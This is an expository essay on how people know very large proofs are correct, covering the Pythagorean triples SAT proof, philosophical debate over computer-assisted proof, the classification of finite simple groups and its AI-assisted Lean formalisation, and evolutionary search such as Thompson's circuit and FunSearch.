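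One half of the result is much easier to check than the other. A computer can confirm in a second that a given colouring of the numbers up to 7,824 works. To show that no colouring works for 7,825, Heule and colleagues had to record how the solver ruled out every case, which took almost 200 terabytes. The record was still 14 terabytes after compression, so they published a 68-gigabyte certificate containing only the list of cases. Anyone can use it to regenerate the proof in about 13,000 hours of processor time and check it in another 16,000. They also checked that the million cases cover every possibility.

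Like Cole's factors, the certificate lets others check the result, but hardly anyone will. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes how a second team repeated the computation, converted the proof into a more detailed format of 389 terabytes, and ran it through a formally verified checker. This took 2,608 days of processor time and confirmed every case. The result still depends on a correct translation of the question into conditions, but that is easy to inspect because the program Heule and colleagues used for it has 19 lines.

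### What explains 7,825?

There is a partial answer. Once the colour of 2,520 is fixed, 2,304 of the numbers have the same colour in every valid colouring up to 7,824. Among them are 5,180 and 5,865, which are always in one part, and 625 and 7,800, which are always in the other. But

5,180² + 5,865² = 7,825² and 625² + 7,800² = 7,825²

so 7,825 cannot go in either part. Heule and colleagues write that this reveals why triples eventually become unavoidable.

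It explains the last step. Someone who knows it can predict, for example, that removing 7,825 from the list would make the colouring possible again. It doesn't explain why those four numbers have their colours. In the problem about sums, each forced colour can be explained in one line. Here the only known reason why 5,180 and 5,865 must have the same colour is that the solver tried every alternative.

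The sums also belong to a theory that people understand. Schur's theorem shows that, for any number of colours, there is a point beyond which some equation a + b = c must have all three numbers in one colour. The computation for two colours only finds that point. For Pythagorean triples, nobody had known whether such a point existed even for two colours. Heule and colleagues conjecture that one exists for every number of colours, but their proof doesn't show how to prove this. They think it conceivable that each number of colours has only an enormous proof by cases, and that the general statement cannot be proved from the usual axioms of mathematics.

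They describe proofs of this kind as "a giant heap of random information", and a later article, *The Science of Brute Force*, approvingly calls them "beyond human understanding". That phrase fits only the proof as a whole. Each step is as simple as the ones about 1 to 5, but nobody can take in all of them together. Nobody knows whether a shorter proof exists that would give a reason, so people may be missing an explanation or there may be none to find.

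### Tymoczko and "Simon says"

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that Appel and Haken had changed what counts as a proof. *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) reconstructs his reasoning as follows. Proofs had always been convincing, surveyable and formalisable. The four-colour proof convinces mathematicians and could in principle be formalised, but it is not surveyable, because nobody could go through the computer's calculations in a lifetime. Mathematicians accept those calculations because they trust the machine and the program, and a machine's reliability is an empirical matter. Tymoczko concluded that an experiment fills a gap in the proof, so the theorem was the first that people know only *a posteriori* (partly from experience) instead of *a priori* (by reasoning alone).

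Tymoczko supported this with a story about mathematicians on Mars. One of them, Simon, is a genius who at first proves his results in the usual way. Later he begins to skip some of the proofs, saying they are too long to write out but that he has verified them himself. His colleagues can reconstruct only some of these proofs, but they admire Simon so much that they accept the other results anyway, and "Simon says" becomes an accepted step in a Martian proof. Tymoczko thought this would no longer be mathematics as we know it, and that an appeal to a computer has the same form. We have much better evidence that computers are reliable than the Martians have about Simon, but it comes from engineering and physics.

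The comparison is unfair to Appel and Haken in one way, because they published a procedure that other people could program for themselves. Simon doesn't tell anyone how he verified his results, so a critic can judge them only by his record. Appel called a proof like theirs "easily replicable", and two of Thomas's students later checked the 1997 proof by writing their own programs, one of them in a different language. But experimenters also repeat procedures to see whether they get the same result, so replicability doesn't show that the evidence was not experimental, although it does show that it was good.

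A more serious difficulty is that Tymoczko sometimes used "surveyable" to mean that a person can check every step, and sometimes to mean that a person can take in the proof as a whole. Secco and Pereira borrow a distinction from the philosopher O. Bradley Bassler, who calls the first *local* surveyability and the second, which involves seeing why the steps are enough to prove the theorem, *global* surveyability. The four-colour proof is surveyable globally but not locally. So is the proof about Pythagorean triples, since anyone can see that a million refuted cases settle the question if they cover all the possibilities. A machine check can help people who complain that they can't survey such a proof if they're worried that it contains a mistake, but not if they're disappointed that it doesn't tell them why the theorem is true.

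Mathematicians at the time disagreed about which part was doubtful. According to Appel, when Haken's son presented the proof at Berkeley, listeners over forty could not believe that a proof by computer was correct, while those under forty could not believe that a proof with 700 pages of hand calculations was. The younger group had some reason for doubt. In the 1980s a student, Ulrich Schmidt, checked about 40 per cent of the discharging part, which people had done by hand, and found an error that Appel and Haken had to repair. The error was in the surveyable part of the proof, which on Tymoczko's account should have been the safer one.

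Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, notes that Tymoczko used "convincing" to mean convincing to mathematicians, so their acceptance is enough. Passing a machine check is usually harder, Paulson says, because no step can be skipped.

### Was there anything new?

In one of two replies published in 1980, Paul Teller argued that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. If a good mathematician writes a proof that a reader cannot follow, it is still a proof in the ordinary sense, and the same should be true if a computer produces it. Doubts about whether it contains a mistake are doubts about whether it is a proof, and are no reason to introduce a new kind of proof.

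Teller is right that a string of valid steps is a proof whether or not anybody has read it. The program that lists every string of symbols, for example, produces proofs that nobody has read. But Tymoczko was also asking how people know that the theorem is true, and for that it matters who has checked the proof and how. Teller's argument that the checking is new, rather than the proof, does not answer this question.

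Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker agreed that the four-colour proof rests partly on experience, but denied that this was new. Anyone who relies on a calculation has to believe that the calculator made no mistakes and that the result on the page is the one the calculation gave. Appel and Haken had to trust 1,200 hours of computing in the same way that a person multiplying Cole's factors by hand trusts a few lines of arithmetic.

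If any reliance on a fallible instrument makes knowledge empirical, as Tymoczko thinks, then knowledge that relies on pencils, eyes and memory is empirical too. That includes almost all mathematical knowledge, apart from proofs short enough to hold in mind at once, and a distinction between a priori and a posteriori is of little use if it puts nearly everything on one side. One can accept that conclusion or look for a way to rely on an instrument without making its reliability part of the evidence.

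### Burge on relying on a computer

The philosopher Tyler Burge chose the second course in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, explain and defend his argument, which begins with memory. Suppose a mathematician in the middle of a proof uses a lemma she remembers proving that morning. She is relying on her memory, but her grounds for the lemma are still the reasoning she remembers, not the fact that she remembers it. If she were inferring the lemma from that fact, her paper would need a premise about how reliable her memory is, and mathematical papers contain no such premises.

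Burge relies here on a distinction between *justification* and *entitlement*. *Cognition through Understanding*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes this distinction as central to his work. A person has a justification for a belief if she can cite good reasons for it, but she can be entitled to a belief without being able to cite any. The mathematician is entitled to trust her memory as long as she has no reason to doubt it, even if she has never tested it.

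Burge says the same about Appel and Haken's computer. They knew what the program was doing at each stage, and it was what they would have done themselves with enough time. The machine was therefore carrying out their reasoning, and they were entitled to accept its output unless they had reason to think that something had gone wrong. Engineers had to test the computer, but only to make sure that it could do this kind of reasoning. The tests are no more part of the proof than an eye test is part of a proof that somebody reads. (Duede and Davey describe the program as checking that 1,834 graphs can be coloured with four colours. In fact it checked that configurations were reducible, which is a stronger property, but Appel and Haken understood that test equally well.)

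Burge contrasts the computer with a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. If the genius is usually right, other people have good inductive evidence for the next result, but they don't know it a priori. Tymoczko's Simon is such a genius, at least in his later work. So Burge and Tymoczko could agree about Simon, but they disagree about whether Appel and Haken's computer is like him.

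One reason to hesitate over comparing the computer to memory is that, in Burge's view, memory only preserves a justification that someone already had. He wrote that a process of this kind "adds no force to a justification or entitlement", in a passage that Malmgren quotes in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*. A mathematician who remembers a lemma she proved that morning has an earlier justification for memory to preserve. Nobody had been through the calculations for the four-colour theorem, so the computer had none to preserve. A defender of Burge can reply that Appel and Haken did have a justification for the procedure, since they could prove that any configuration that passes the test is reducible. But they had to learn from the computer whether a particular configuration passed.

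The other problem is that an entitlement lasts only as long as there is no reason for doubt, and in 1976 there was reason for it. Programs often contain mistakes, and few people had experience of using one in a proof. Running the same program again does little to help, as Gonthier points out, because it will repeat any mistake the programmer made. Independent programs help much more, but only by providing evidence from experience. Burge could say that this evidence only restores the entitlement, just as a mathematician who had a fever yesterday might check whether she can trust her memory of that day. That seems reasonable, but it means that even if the theorem is known a priori, people's right to be confident in it depended for some years on how the tests turned out.

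### An opaque producer and a transparent checker

Burge's argument applies to programs that their users understand. Duede and Davey ask what happens when the result comes from an opaque neural network. Suppose a network has been trained to identify graphs that can be coloured with four colours, and has never been wrong. If it classifies every graph on a list as colourable in this way, that is good inductive evidence that they all are. But nobody knows what the network did, so nobody can say that it did their reasoning for them, which puts it in the same position as Burge's genius.

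Suppose an AI system writes a formal proof far too long for anyone to read, and people run a proof checker on it. The checker is transparent, because at any moment someone who understands it can say which inference it is examining and what would make that inference valid. Duede and Davey conclude that if the proof passes, the checker's users know a priori that a correct proof exists, and therefore that the theorem is true, even though the system that produced the proof is opaque.

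If Burge is right about Appel and Haken, this conclusion seems to follow. The argument needs only a string of symbols from the AI system, so it would work equally well if the string came from a lucky guess or blind search. The 2016 proof about Pythagorean triples had nearly this form. People had written the solvers' rules, so the solvers were not opaque in the way neural networks are, but they were complicated and nobody could follow what they did in a million cases. Anyone who accepts the result can rely on the checker instead of following the solvers' work.

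Those who reject Burge's argument can still accept most of this. For them the knowledge is a posteriori, because it depends on a machine having worked properly, but it may be very secure. The logician Dag Prawitz, for example, thinks that people know the four-colour theorem only a posteriori, but that a computer's report of a proof can deserve more trust than a human's. Settling whether such knowledge is a priori or a posteriori would not change how much reason anyone has to rely on a theorem.

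It does matter who understands the checker. Appel and Haken understood their own program, but most people who believe the four-colour theorem have never looked at it and rely on the word of those who have. Burge thinks that accepting what other people say can also preserve a priori knowledge, and he extended this account of testimony to computer-aided proof, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*. Even on his view, somebody at the end of the chain of testimony has to understand how the checker works.

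The person who writes a proof checker need not understand the proof it checks. They may be able to say that the program has reached inference 15,435 and that the step is a valid use of a familiar rule. But they may have no more idea than anyone else why the proof needs that step, which Poincaré thought most readers would want to know.

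## The classification of finite simple groups: a proof no single person holds

A proof can become too large for one person to grasp even without a computer. Between about 1950 and 2004, more than a hundred mathematicians proved a theorem that lists all the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Each part of the proof had an author who could explain it, but no one has mastered all of it. For about twenty years, most mathematicians also believed the proof was finished, although a large part of it was missing.

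### Groups and simple groups

A *group* is a collection of transformations in which doing one after another always gives a member of the collection, and each can be undone by a member. For example, a regular pentagon looks the same after a turn of 0, 72, 144, 216 or 288 degrees, and these five turns form a group. A turn of 72 degrees followed by one of 144 is a turn of 216, and a turn of 288 undoes a turn of 72. A regular hexagon has six such turns, the multiples of 60 degrees.

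The hexagon's group breaks down into smaller ones. Joining every second corner of the hexagon gives two overlapping triangles. Turns of 0, 120 and 240 degrees keep each triangle in place and form a group of three. The other turns swap the triangles. If we track only whether a turn swaps them, we get a group of two. The pentagon's group can't break down like this, because the size of a smaller group always divides the size of the larger one, and 5 is prime. The same is true of any regular polygon with a prime number of sides.

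A group can contain smaller groups and still not break down. A dodecahedron, the solid with twelve pentagonal faces, has 60 rotations, and five of them turn it about the line through the centres of two opposite faces. These five form a smaller group, but rotating the dodecahedron can move that line to a different one, which turns the smaller group into another. The larger group can break down only if it contains a smaller group that all such moves leave unchanged, called a *normal* subgroup. A group is *simple* if its only normal subgroups are itself and the group that contains just the turn of 0 degrees. The dodecahedron's rotation group is the smallest simple group apart from those of the polygons.

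Every finite group breaks down into simple groups in essentially one way, much as a whole number breaks down into primes. Unlike primes, however, the same simple groups can combine to form different groups. For example, the six rotations of a regular hexagon and the six symmetries of an equilateral triangle (its rotations and flips) both break down into simple groups of two and three elements. They are different groups because the order matters when a triangle is turned and flipped, but not when a hexagon is turned twice.

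The classification theorem states that every finite simple group is one of the following:

- the rotations of a regular polygon with a prime number of sides (for 2, a group with a single half-turn)
- an alternating group, which consists of the rearrangements of five or more objects that an even number of swaps can produce
- a member of one of 16 infinite families "of Lie type", which are roughly groups of matrices over finite number systems
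- one of 26 *sporadic* groups, which belong to no infinite family

Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) recounts that Émile Mathieu discovered the first five sporadic groups in the 1860s and 1870s, and that nobody found another until 1965. The largest, the Monster, has about 8 × 10^53 elements. Finding such groups was hard, but most of the work in the classification went into proving that there are no others.

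### How the work was divided

In 1954 Richard Brauer, a German mathematician at Harvard, urged his colleagues to study simple groups through their *involutions*, the elements that cancel out when applied twice, as a half-turn does. The elements that give the same result whether applied before or after a given involution form a smaller group, its *centraliser*. Brauer and K. A. Fowler proved that only finitely many simple groups can have an involution with a given centraliser. Zvonimir Janko used this approach to find the sporadic group of 1965. He started with a centraliser structured like the group of 120 symmetries of the dodecahedron, counting reflections, and arrived at a simple group with 175,560 elements.

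Walter Feit and John Thompson showed in 1963 that every simple group outside the polygon family has an even number of elements. Any group of even size contains an involution, so Brauer's approach applies to all of these simple groups.

There was no overall plan until June 1972, when Daniel Gorenstein presented one in Chicago. *Big mathematics*, by Remmert and Waldecker, describes the plan. Gorenstein supposed that some simple group was missing from the list and considered the smallest such group, as Kempe had considered the smallest map that needs five colours. All smaller simple groups would then be on the list, so mathematicians could use what they knew about them to study the missing group's parts. He split the possibilities into cases and said which ones published work already covered, which he had an idea for, and which he expected trouble with.

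Mathematicians split the groups mainly by whether their centralisers resemble those in matrix groups over number systems where 1 + 1 = 0. They called the groups that meet this condition groups of characteristic 2 type, and divided them further by a number e(G). This number is the largest number of independent, commuting elements of the same odd prime order inside certain subgroups connected with the prime 2. General methods work when e(G) is at least 3, but groups with e(G) = 2, called *quasithin*, needed special treatment.

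This plan let a young mathematician work on one case without mastering the others. Participants told Remmert and Waldecker that the programme had seemed good but completely unrealistic. Yet in 1976 Jon Alperin wrote to Feit that he felt "the ball game is over". Gorenstein assigned tasks and kept track of progress, and colleagues called him the project's "CEO" and "godfather".

Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon later estimated the proof at 10,000 to 15,000 pages in some 500 articles. They admitted that it contained duplications and false starts. For most of the period nobody could have stated the theorem precisely, because mathematicians kept finding new simple groups.

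### The missing case

By about 1980 specialists agreed that the classification was finished, and Gorenstein announced it in 1983. In December 1985 Scientific American's *The Enormous Theorem* told a wider public that the proof was 15,000 pages long. But nobody had published a proof for the quasithin groups. Geoffrey Mason's long manuscript on them was incomplete, and closing the gap required deep new work. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed it in two volumes totalling about 1,220 pages, published in 2004.

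The specialists had good reasons to believe the theorem. They had settled Gorenstein's cases one after another, and nobody had found a new simple group for years. But people had treated this evidence that the list was complete as a proof. The division of labour made this easy. Someone working on one case could check every line of it and find nothing wrong, because the fault lay in somebody else's. Gorenstein oversaw the whole proof, but he had to rely on what others told him about its parts.

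Kempe's mistake also went unnoticed for years, but a careful reader could have found it in his proof. The published papers on the classification contained no proof of the quasithin case, so reading them carefully would not have revealed a mistake in it. To notice the gap, a reader would have had to list everything the theorem needed and look for each item, and few people could draw up that list.

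### A proof for people who were not there

Gorenstein, Lyons and Solomon set out to write a shorter, second-generation proof, collected in one place, that later mathematicians could study without having taken part in the first. nLab's *classification of finite simple groups* gives an estimate of 5,000 pages in 11 volumes. Gorenstein died in 1992, two years before the first volume came out. Eight volumes had appeared by 2018, and two more followed in 2021 and 2023 with Inna Capdeboscq as a co-author.

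In 2012 the historian Alma Steingart wrote that the project was meant to prevent "uninvention", a term two sociologists had used for the possible loss of the skills needed to design nuclear weapons. For the classification, this would mean that the papers were still in libraries but nobody knew which ones were needed or how they fitted together. Much of that knowledge had passed between people at conferences and year-long programmes, and those people were getting old. Alperin died in 2025. Aschbacher was born in 1944 and Solomon in 1948.

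Shorter guides help readers follow the proof. Gorenstein outlined one side of the main case split in a 1983 book, and Aschbacher, Lyons, Smith and Solomon outlined the other in 2011. Scientific American compared their 350-page book to CliffsNotes, the American study guides that summarize books for students.

### Forty-three million lines

Computers came to the classification late. Gonthier, who had formalised the four-colour theorem, led a team that did the same for the Feit–Thompson theorem in 2012. Microsoft's *Theorem Proof Gains Acclaim* reports that the work took more than six years, although the theorem is only the first major step of the classification.

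AI sped up the formalisation. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) describes a system from Tsinghua University in Beijing that formalised this theorem and three that build on it in about seven months. In September a member of the team still thought the full classification was very far off. On 26 October 2026 the company Axiom released a complete formal proof in Lean, which its staff had produced by directing dozens of AI agents for 24 days. The proof has about 43.1 million lines, and reading it at one line per second without a break would take more than sixteen months.

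The agents followed the first-generation proof rather than finding a new route to the theorem, and so they discovered problems in it (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*). Most were small, such as misprints and missing conditions, but Axiom counts 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem.

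The proof that the list of finite simple groups is complete depends on the unbalanced group theorem, which classifies the unbalanced groups. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, defines these using O(G), the largest normal subgroup of a group G that has an odd number of elements. G is *unbalanced* if it has an involution with centraliser C such that O(C) is not contained in O(G). In a simple group of even size, O(G) contains only the identity, so the group is unbalanced when some such O(C) contains any other element.

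The theorem is true, but its 1986 proof relied on a false claim. According to *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, the claim was John Walter's and fails for PSL₂(49), a matrix group with 58,800 elements. So the classification proof still had a gap after 2004, when mathematicians thought Aschbacher and Smith had completed it. Axiom worked on the repair with Lyons and Solomon, who had worked on the original proof, and the repair uses a theory that Solomon developed in 1976.

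### Who knows the theorem?

The philosopher John Hardwig considered this sort of dependence in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), before the quasithin gap was closed. He argued that a person can have good reasons to believe a claim without having any evidence for it, if she has good reasons to think that somebody else has the evidence. Her reasons are only reasons to trust the expert and add nothing to the case for the claim itself. A chain of such appeals therefore has to end with somebody who has the evidence.

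Experts depend on each other in this way as well. Hardwig's main example is a physics paper with 99 authors, who found 47 events involving charmed particles in about two and a half million photographs. Collecting the data alone took around 50 person-years, and many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig reduced such cases to a pattern, given here with names in place of his letters:

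1. Ann knows m.
2. Bob knows n.
3. Carl knows that Ann knows m, and that o follows from m.
4. Dana knows that Bob knows n and that Carl knows o, and that p follows from n and o together.
5. Ed knows that Dana knows p.

Nobody has all the evidence for p, but Hardwig thought it absurd to deny that p is known, since much of science would then not be knowledge. So either Dana and Ed know p "vicariously", without having the evidence or perhaps fully understanding it, or only the community of all five knows p. Hardwig left the choice to the reader, but noted that the second option preserves the old idea that a knower must understand what it knows and have the evidence for it.

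The quasithin gap shows how the pattern fails. Suppose Bob is still working on n, but Dana thinks he has finished. Everything looks the same to Dana and Ed as before, and p may be true, but the chain no longer ends in evidence. Group theorists in 1985 were in this position. They had a true belief and good reasons for it, as in Gettier's cases, but they did not know the theorem by proof.

*Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration* (Habgood-Coote and Tanswell, 2023) examines the classification and concludes that the best account of its standing is "essentially and ineliminably social". Philosophers disagree about what it takes for a group to know something. On an individual account, the group knows only what its members know, so the classification counts as known only if vicarious knowledge is enough. On a joint-commitment account, associated with Margaret Gilbert, a group believes something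 when its members are committed to accepting it as a body. This account fits the mood of the early 1980s well, but a commitment can't supply a missing proof. It also fits some contributors badly. Remmert and Waldecker found many relevant papers from the Soviet Union but hardly any sign of exchange across the Iron Curtain, and mathematicians don't join a commitment with others just because those others use their results.

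Habgood-Coote's *Group Knowledge, Questions, and the Division of Epistemic Labour* argues for a distributed account, on which a group can know an answer because its members know parts of it, provided that the whole answer is available for the group to act on. This account gives the most plausible verdicts here. In 1985 one part of the proof did not exist, so the group did not know the theorem by proof. If uninvention had happened, the group would have lost its knowledge even if every page had survived, because nobody could have put the parts together.

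The flaw that Axiom found is a harder case, but it seems too harsh to conclude that nobody knew the theorem from the first-generation proof until October 2026. Strictly, a proof with a false step proves nothing. But Solomon's theory of 1976 was already there to build on, whereas in 1983 nobody had anything close to the missing 1,220 pages. If one repairable error ruled out knowledge, few very long proofs would provide any.

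The formal proof also gives a reason to doubt the word "ineliminably". If Duede and Davey are right about transparent checkers, a person who understands Lean's kernel and the theorem's statement can now know that the theorem is true without trusting a hundred group theorists. She still depends on other people, including those who built her computer, but she doesn't have to take anyone's word that the quasithin case is finished, so her knowledge of the theorem is much less social than Gorenstein's was.

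### Can understanding be divided too?

Dana can use Carl's result on his word alone, without knowing why it holds, but she can't get his understanding that way. Still, if understanding consists of abilities, as Avigad holds, a community might have abilities that none of its members has alone. The repair of 2026 is some evidence for this. When one of the steps turned out to be false, specialists could help work out a replacement.

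But somebody has to know which specialist to ask. If each of the hundred authors understood one case perfectly but had no idea what it was for, every part of the proof would be understood, yet nobody could explain why there is no twenty-seventh sporadic group. One more person who knew the plan could explain that the smallest missing group would have to fall under one of the cases, and could send anyone who asked why a particular case is impossible to the right author. She would need to know only what each case establishes and why the cases together cover everything, not how each case works.

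It seems that understanding can be divided, but only if someone connects the pieces. Remmert and Waldecker reach a similar conclusion from the history. They think that the project could have succeeded without Gorenstein, perhaps decades later, but that such a proof needs "at least one person with the whole picture in mind". Lean's kernel can confirm that all the pieces fit, which is more than Gorenstein could do in 1983, but this check doesn't show why they are the right pieces. Axiom's project also has an interactive map of the proof's dependencies. A newcomer could use it to find the part she needs, though she would still have to work out why the overall plan succeeds.

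The proof shows that there are 26 sporadic groups by eliminating every other possibility. Nobody has a simple reason why the number is 26, including people who understand the proof as a whole.

The proofs about map colouring and Pythagorean triples each follow a plan that is easy to understand, but nobody can take in all the cases. In the classification, people understood the cases, or thought they did, as with Walter's claim, but few could take in the plan. This difference matters when something goes wrong. If one of the million cases in the Pythagorean triples proof contained an error, people could only run the solver on it again, whereas when Walter's claim failed, some people still knew what it had been for.

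## Search by variation and selection

Search by variation and selection can sometimes find a solution without specialists who understand its parts or anyone who knows the plan. The classification of finite simple groups needed both. A program makes some candidates, tests them, keeps the best scorers, changes those slightly to make new ones, and repeats this many times. Engineers have found circuits and antennas this way, and mathematicians have found record-breaking constructions. In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that all discovery works like this, even when the discoverer seems to know exactly what to do.

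### Campbell's thesis

Campbell called the process *blind variation and selective retention*. Cziko's *Without Miracles* quotes his claim that it is "fundamental to all inductive achievements, to all genuine increases in knowledge". Campbell reasoned that what people already know can't tell them which attempt at finding something new will succeed, so they have to try something and see. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his conclusion that anyone who discovers something new has to explore further than they can foresee, and that the search is "in this sense blind".

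Campbell did not make it very clear what "blind" means. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, points out that he never required the variations to be random, never defined the word precisely and later tried to replace it with "unjustified". Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian ‘blind’ hypothesis formation revisited*, separates three things it could mean:

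- *random*: every candidate is equally likely to come up
- *undirected*: whatever makes a candidate good has no influence on whether it comes up
- *unjustified*: the producer does not know in advance whether the candidate is any good

Genetic mutations are undirected but not random. Ultraviolet light makes some more common than others, regardless of whether they would help the organism. Blind search is also undirected. Campbell's thesis is most plausible if "blind" only means unjustified, since people who already know that an idea will work can't discover that it does.

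The main objection is that human guesses are guided. The German chemist August Kekulé reportedly worked out the structure of benzene while daydreaming of a snake seizing its own tail. But he already knew a great deal about benzene, which made him more likely to think of a ring of atoms, and he then used the same knowledge to judge the idea. Kronfeldner concludes that Kekulé's guess was directed, unlike a mutation, even though he could not be sure it was right.

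*The Principle of Blind Variation* replies that the guiding knowledge itself came from earlier trial and error. That may be true, but it only moves the blindness to an earlier time, and Kekulé's guess was still guided. Campbell gave a better reply when discussing the Logic Theorist, an early program by Herbert Simon and his colleagues that proved theorems in logic and used rules of thumb to skip unpromising steps. The blog post *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?* (2020) quotes him as saying that such selectivity "does not in any sense explain an innovative solution". It narrows the search, but the searcher still has to find the answer among the remaining candidates.

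Cole's search for the factors of 2^67 − 1 fits this description. His theory ruled out most candidates but did not identify the factor among those that remained. "Not in any sense" is too strong, though, because the theory helps explain how one person could finish the search by hand.

Simonton now treats blindness as a matter of degree. He measures how "sighted" an idea is by multiplying three numbers between 0 and 1: the probability p that the person thinks of it straight away, its usefulness u, and the person's prior knowledge v of how useful it is. Someone who solves a quadratic equation with the standard formula scores 1 on all three. Simonton defines a creative idea as original, useful and surprising, which means p and v must both be less than 1, so no creative idea is fully sighted.

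This makes Campbell's thesis true by definition but leaves it with very little content. With p = 0.9, u = 1 and v = 0.9, the score is 0.81, and such a person is hardly searching blindly. Kronfeldner seems right that the two sides now largely agree about how people get ideas and disagree only about whether to call the process blind. How much searching was left after knowledge had narrowed the options matters more than whether any was left. The next example is therefore one where the variation really was undirected.

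### Thompson's circuit

In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex set out to produce a circuit that could distinguish a tone of 1 kilohertz from one of 10 kilohertz. The circuit was to output a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 for the other. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose cells a computer can rewire at any time. He used only a 10 × 10 corner of the chip's 64 × 64 cells. Each cell could exchange signals with its four neighbours and combine its inputs by a simple logical rule. A string of 1,800 bits set the rules and connections for all hundred cells.

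The task is easy with a clock, because a circuit can time each wave. Thompson provided no clock and no other components. A signal passes through a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, while the waves of the two tones last about 100,000 and 1,000,000 nanoseconds. Many people thought that a hundred such cells could not do it. Thompson, in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, describes the procedure:

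1. A computer generated 50 random strings of 1,800 bits.
2. It loaded each string onto the chip, fed the resulting circuit five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored it by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones.
3. It copied the best string unchanged into the next generation. It made the other 49 from high-scoring strings, usually by joining parts of two of them, and flipped an average of 2.7 bits in each.
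4. It repeated steps 2 and 3 for 5,000 generations.

None of the first 50 circuits could do the task. The best put out a constant 5 volts and scored slightly above zero because of noise. After 220 generations, the best circuit did little more than copy its input. By generation 3,500 the output looked perfect, and the last stray pulses disappeared at around generation 4,100. The run took two to three weeks, during which Thompson worked on another project.

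The computer tested about 250,000 circuits out of some 10^542 possible bit strings. It used no knowledge of tones or circuits to choose which bits to flip. The search was short because the test gave partial credit, so each small improvement became the starting point for the next. Cziko illustrates the difference partial credit makes with a thief who has stolen a bank card. The thief learns nothing about the right PIN from a wrong one, so he may have to try all 10,000. A farmer deciding how much fertiliser to use has an easier problem, because each harvest shows whether to use more or less.

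Thompson learned the same thing from earlier experiments that failed. In those, he had scored circuits only by whether their output was above or below the voltage that separates a logical 1 from a 0. Making the search feasible therefore took some understanding. Thompson had to know how to reward a circuit that was slightly better than another, but he did not need to know how the finished circuit would work.

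### What people could find out about it

Thompson then tested which cells mattered by holding the output of one cell after another constant. Only 32 of the hundred made any difference. Some of these had no connection to the circuit's output. One didn't send its signal anywhere, yet the circuit worked very badly when Thompson held that cell's output constant. He suspected that such cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic effects.

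He and a colleague later analysed the circuit in more detail and found that its output changes only when the input wave drops from high to low. While the input is high, all the circuit's feedback loops settle into a fixed state within about 20 nanoseconds, and nothing more seems to happen for the remaining 50 or 500 microseconds. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the drop, the output correctly reflects how long the input was high. They measured the chip's power consumption, monitored its internal signals and built a detector for very brief pulses, but found no activity during the wait. Neither a simulation nor a copy made from separate chips could do the task. Their best guess was that a stray electrical charge slowly builds up or leaks away somewhere in the chip.

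They could explain much of the rest. Once the input drops, part of the circuit oscillates in one of two ways, depending on how long the input was high. They understood how the other parts turn this into a steady output. The unconnected cells lie along the path of signals whose timing is critical, and probably alter the delays slightly. Even without solving the central mystery, they could say that the circuit was unlikely to fail suddenly after months of use, because each wave resets it to the same state.

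The circuit worked perfectly over the range of about ten degrees Celsius that the chip had experienced during the experiment, but began to make mistakes outside it. Thompson could explain this in general terms, because without a clock the circuit's timing depends on components whose speed varies with temperature. But to see how it behaved outside the range, he had to put a 60-watt light bulb near the chip and, on a cool evening, open the laboratory windows. When he loaded the circuit onto another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent, and it took another 100 generations to restore perfect performance.

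Selection keeps any circuit that passes the test, including one that depends on the particular chip and room in which it was tested. Thompson proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures, which should favour circuits that work on all of them. Human designers usually avoid the problem by dividing a circuit into parts and limiting how the parts affect each other. They do this so they can understand the design, but it also makes the circuit less dependent on a particular chip's quirks.

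Evolved designs can be less fragile than this. In 2006 NASA launched three small satellites with antennas whose odd, bent-wire shape came from an evolutionary algorithm. The engineers had scored the candidates in a simulation based on well-understood physics, so the design could not depend on the peculiarities of one piece of wire.

### FunSearch

Thompson's program changed bits regardless of what they did. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, used a language model to propose changes instead. Its best-known result concerns *cap sets*. Take all strings of n digits in which each digit is 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a collection of these strings that contains no three different strings whose digits in every position are either all the same or all different. The problem is to find the largest cap set for each n.

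For n = 8 there are 6,561 strings. The 256 strings that use only 0 and 1 form a cap set, because any three of them disagree in some position, and their digits there cannot all be different when only two digits are available. Mathematicians had found cleverer constructions with up to 496 strings, and FunSearch found one with 512.

Duede (2025), in *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity*, describes how the system works:

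1. Researchers write a skeleton program that builds a cap set from a ranking of the strings. They leave out the function that does the ranking.
2. A language model, trained on computer code but not specially on mathematics, writes this function.
3. The computer runs the completed program, and an evaluator checks whether the result is a cap set. If it is, the score is the number of strings in it.
4. A database stores the valid programs with their scores.
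5. The system shows the language model some of the best programs so far and asks for a better one. It then returns to step 3.

The system repeated this loop about a million times. Like Levin's universal search, it looked for a program instead of the answer. But a ranking function may be hundreds of characters long, and Levin's method would need far more than a million steps to reach one. The language model shortened the search because it mostly proposes plausible code and can reuse features of earlier programs that scored well. In Kronfeldner's terms, its proposals are directed but unjustified, since most of them fail.

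Duede compares FunSearch with the proof of the four-colour theorem. Appel and Haken devised a mathematical plan, and their computer carried it out. In FunSearch, by contrast, only the evaluator contains anything specific to cap sets, and the same system works on quite different problems. Duede concludes that the approach may well be creative but does not involve *mathematical* creativity, and that such systems make mathematicians' expertise less central to problem-solving.

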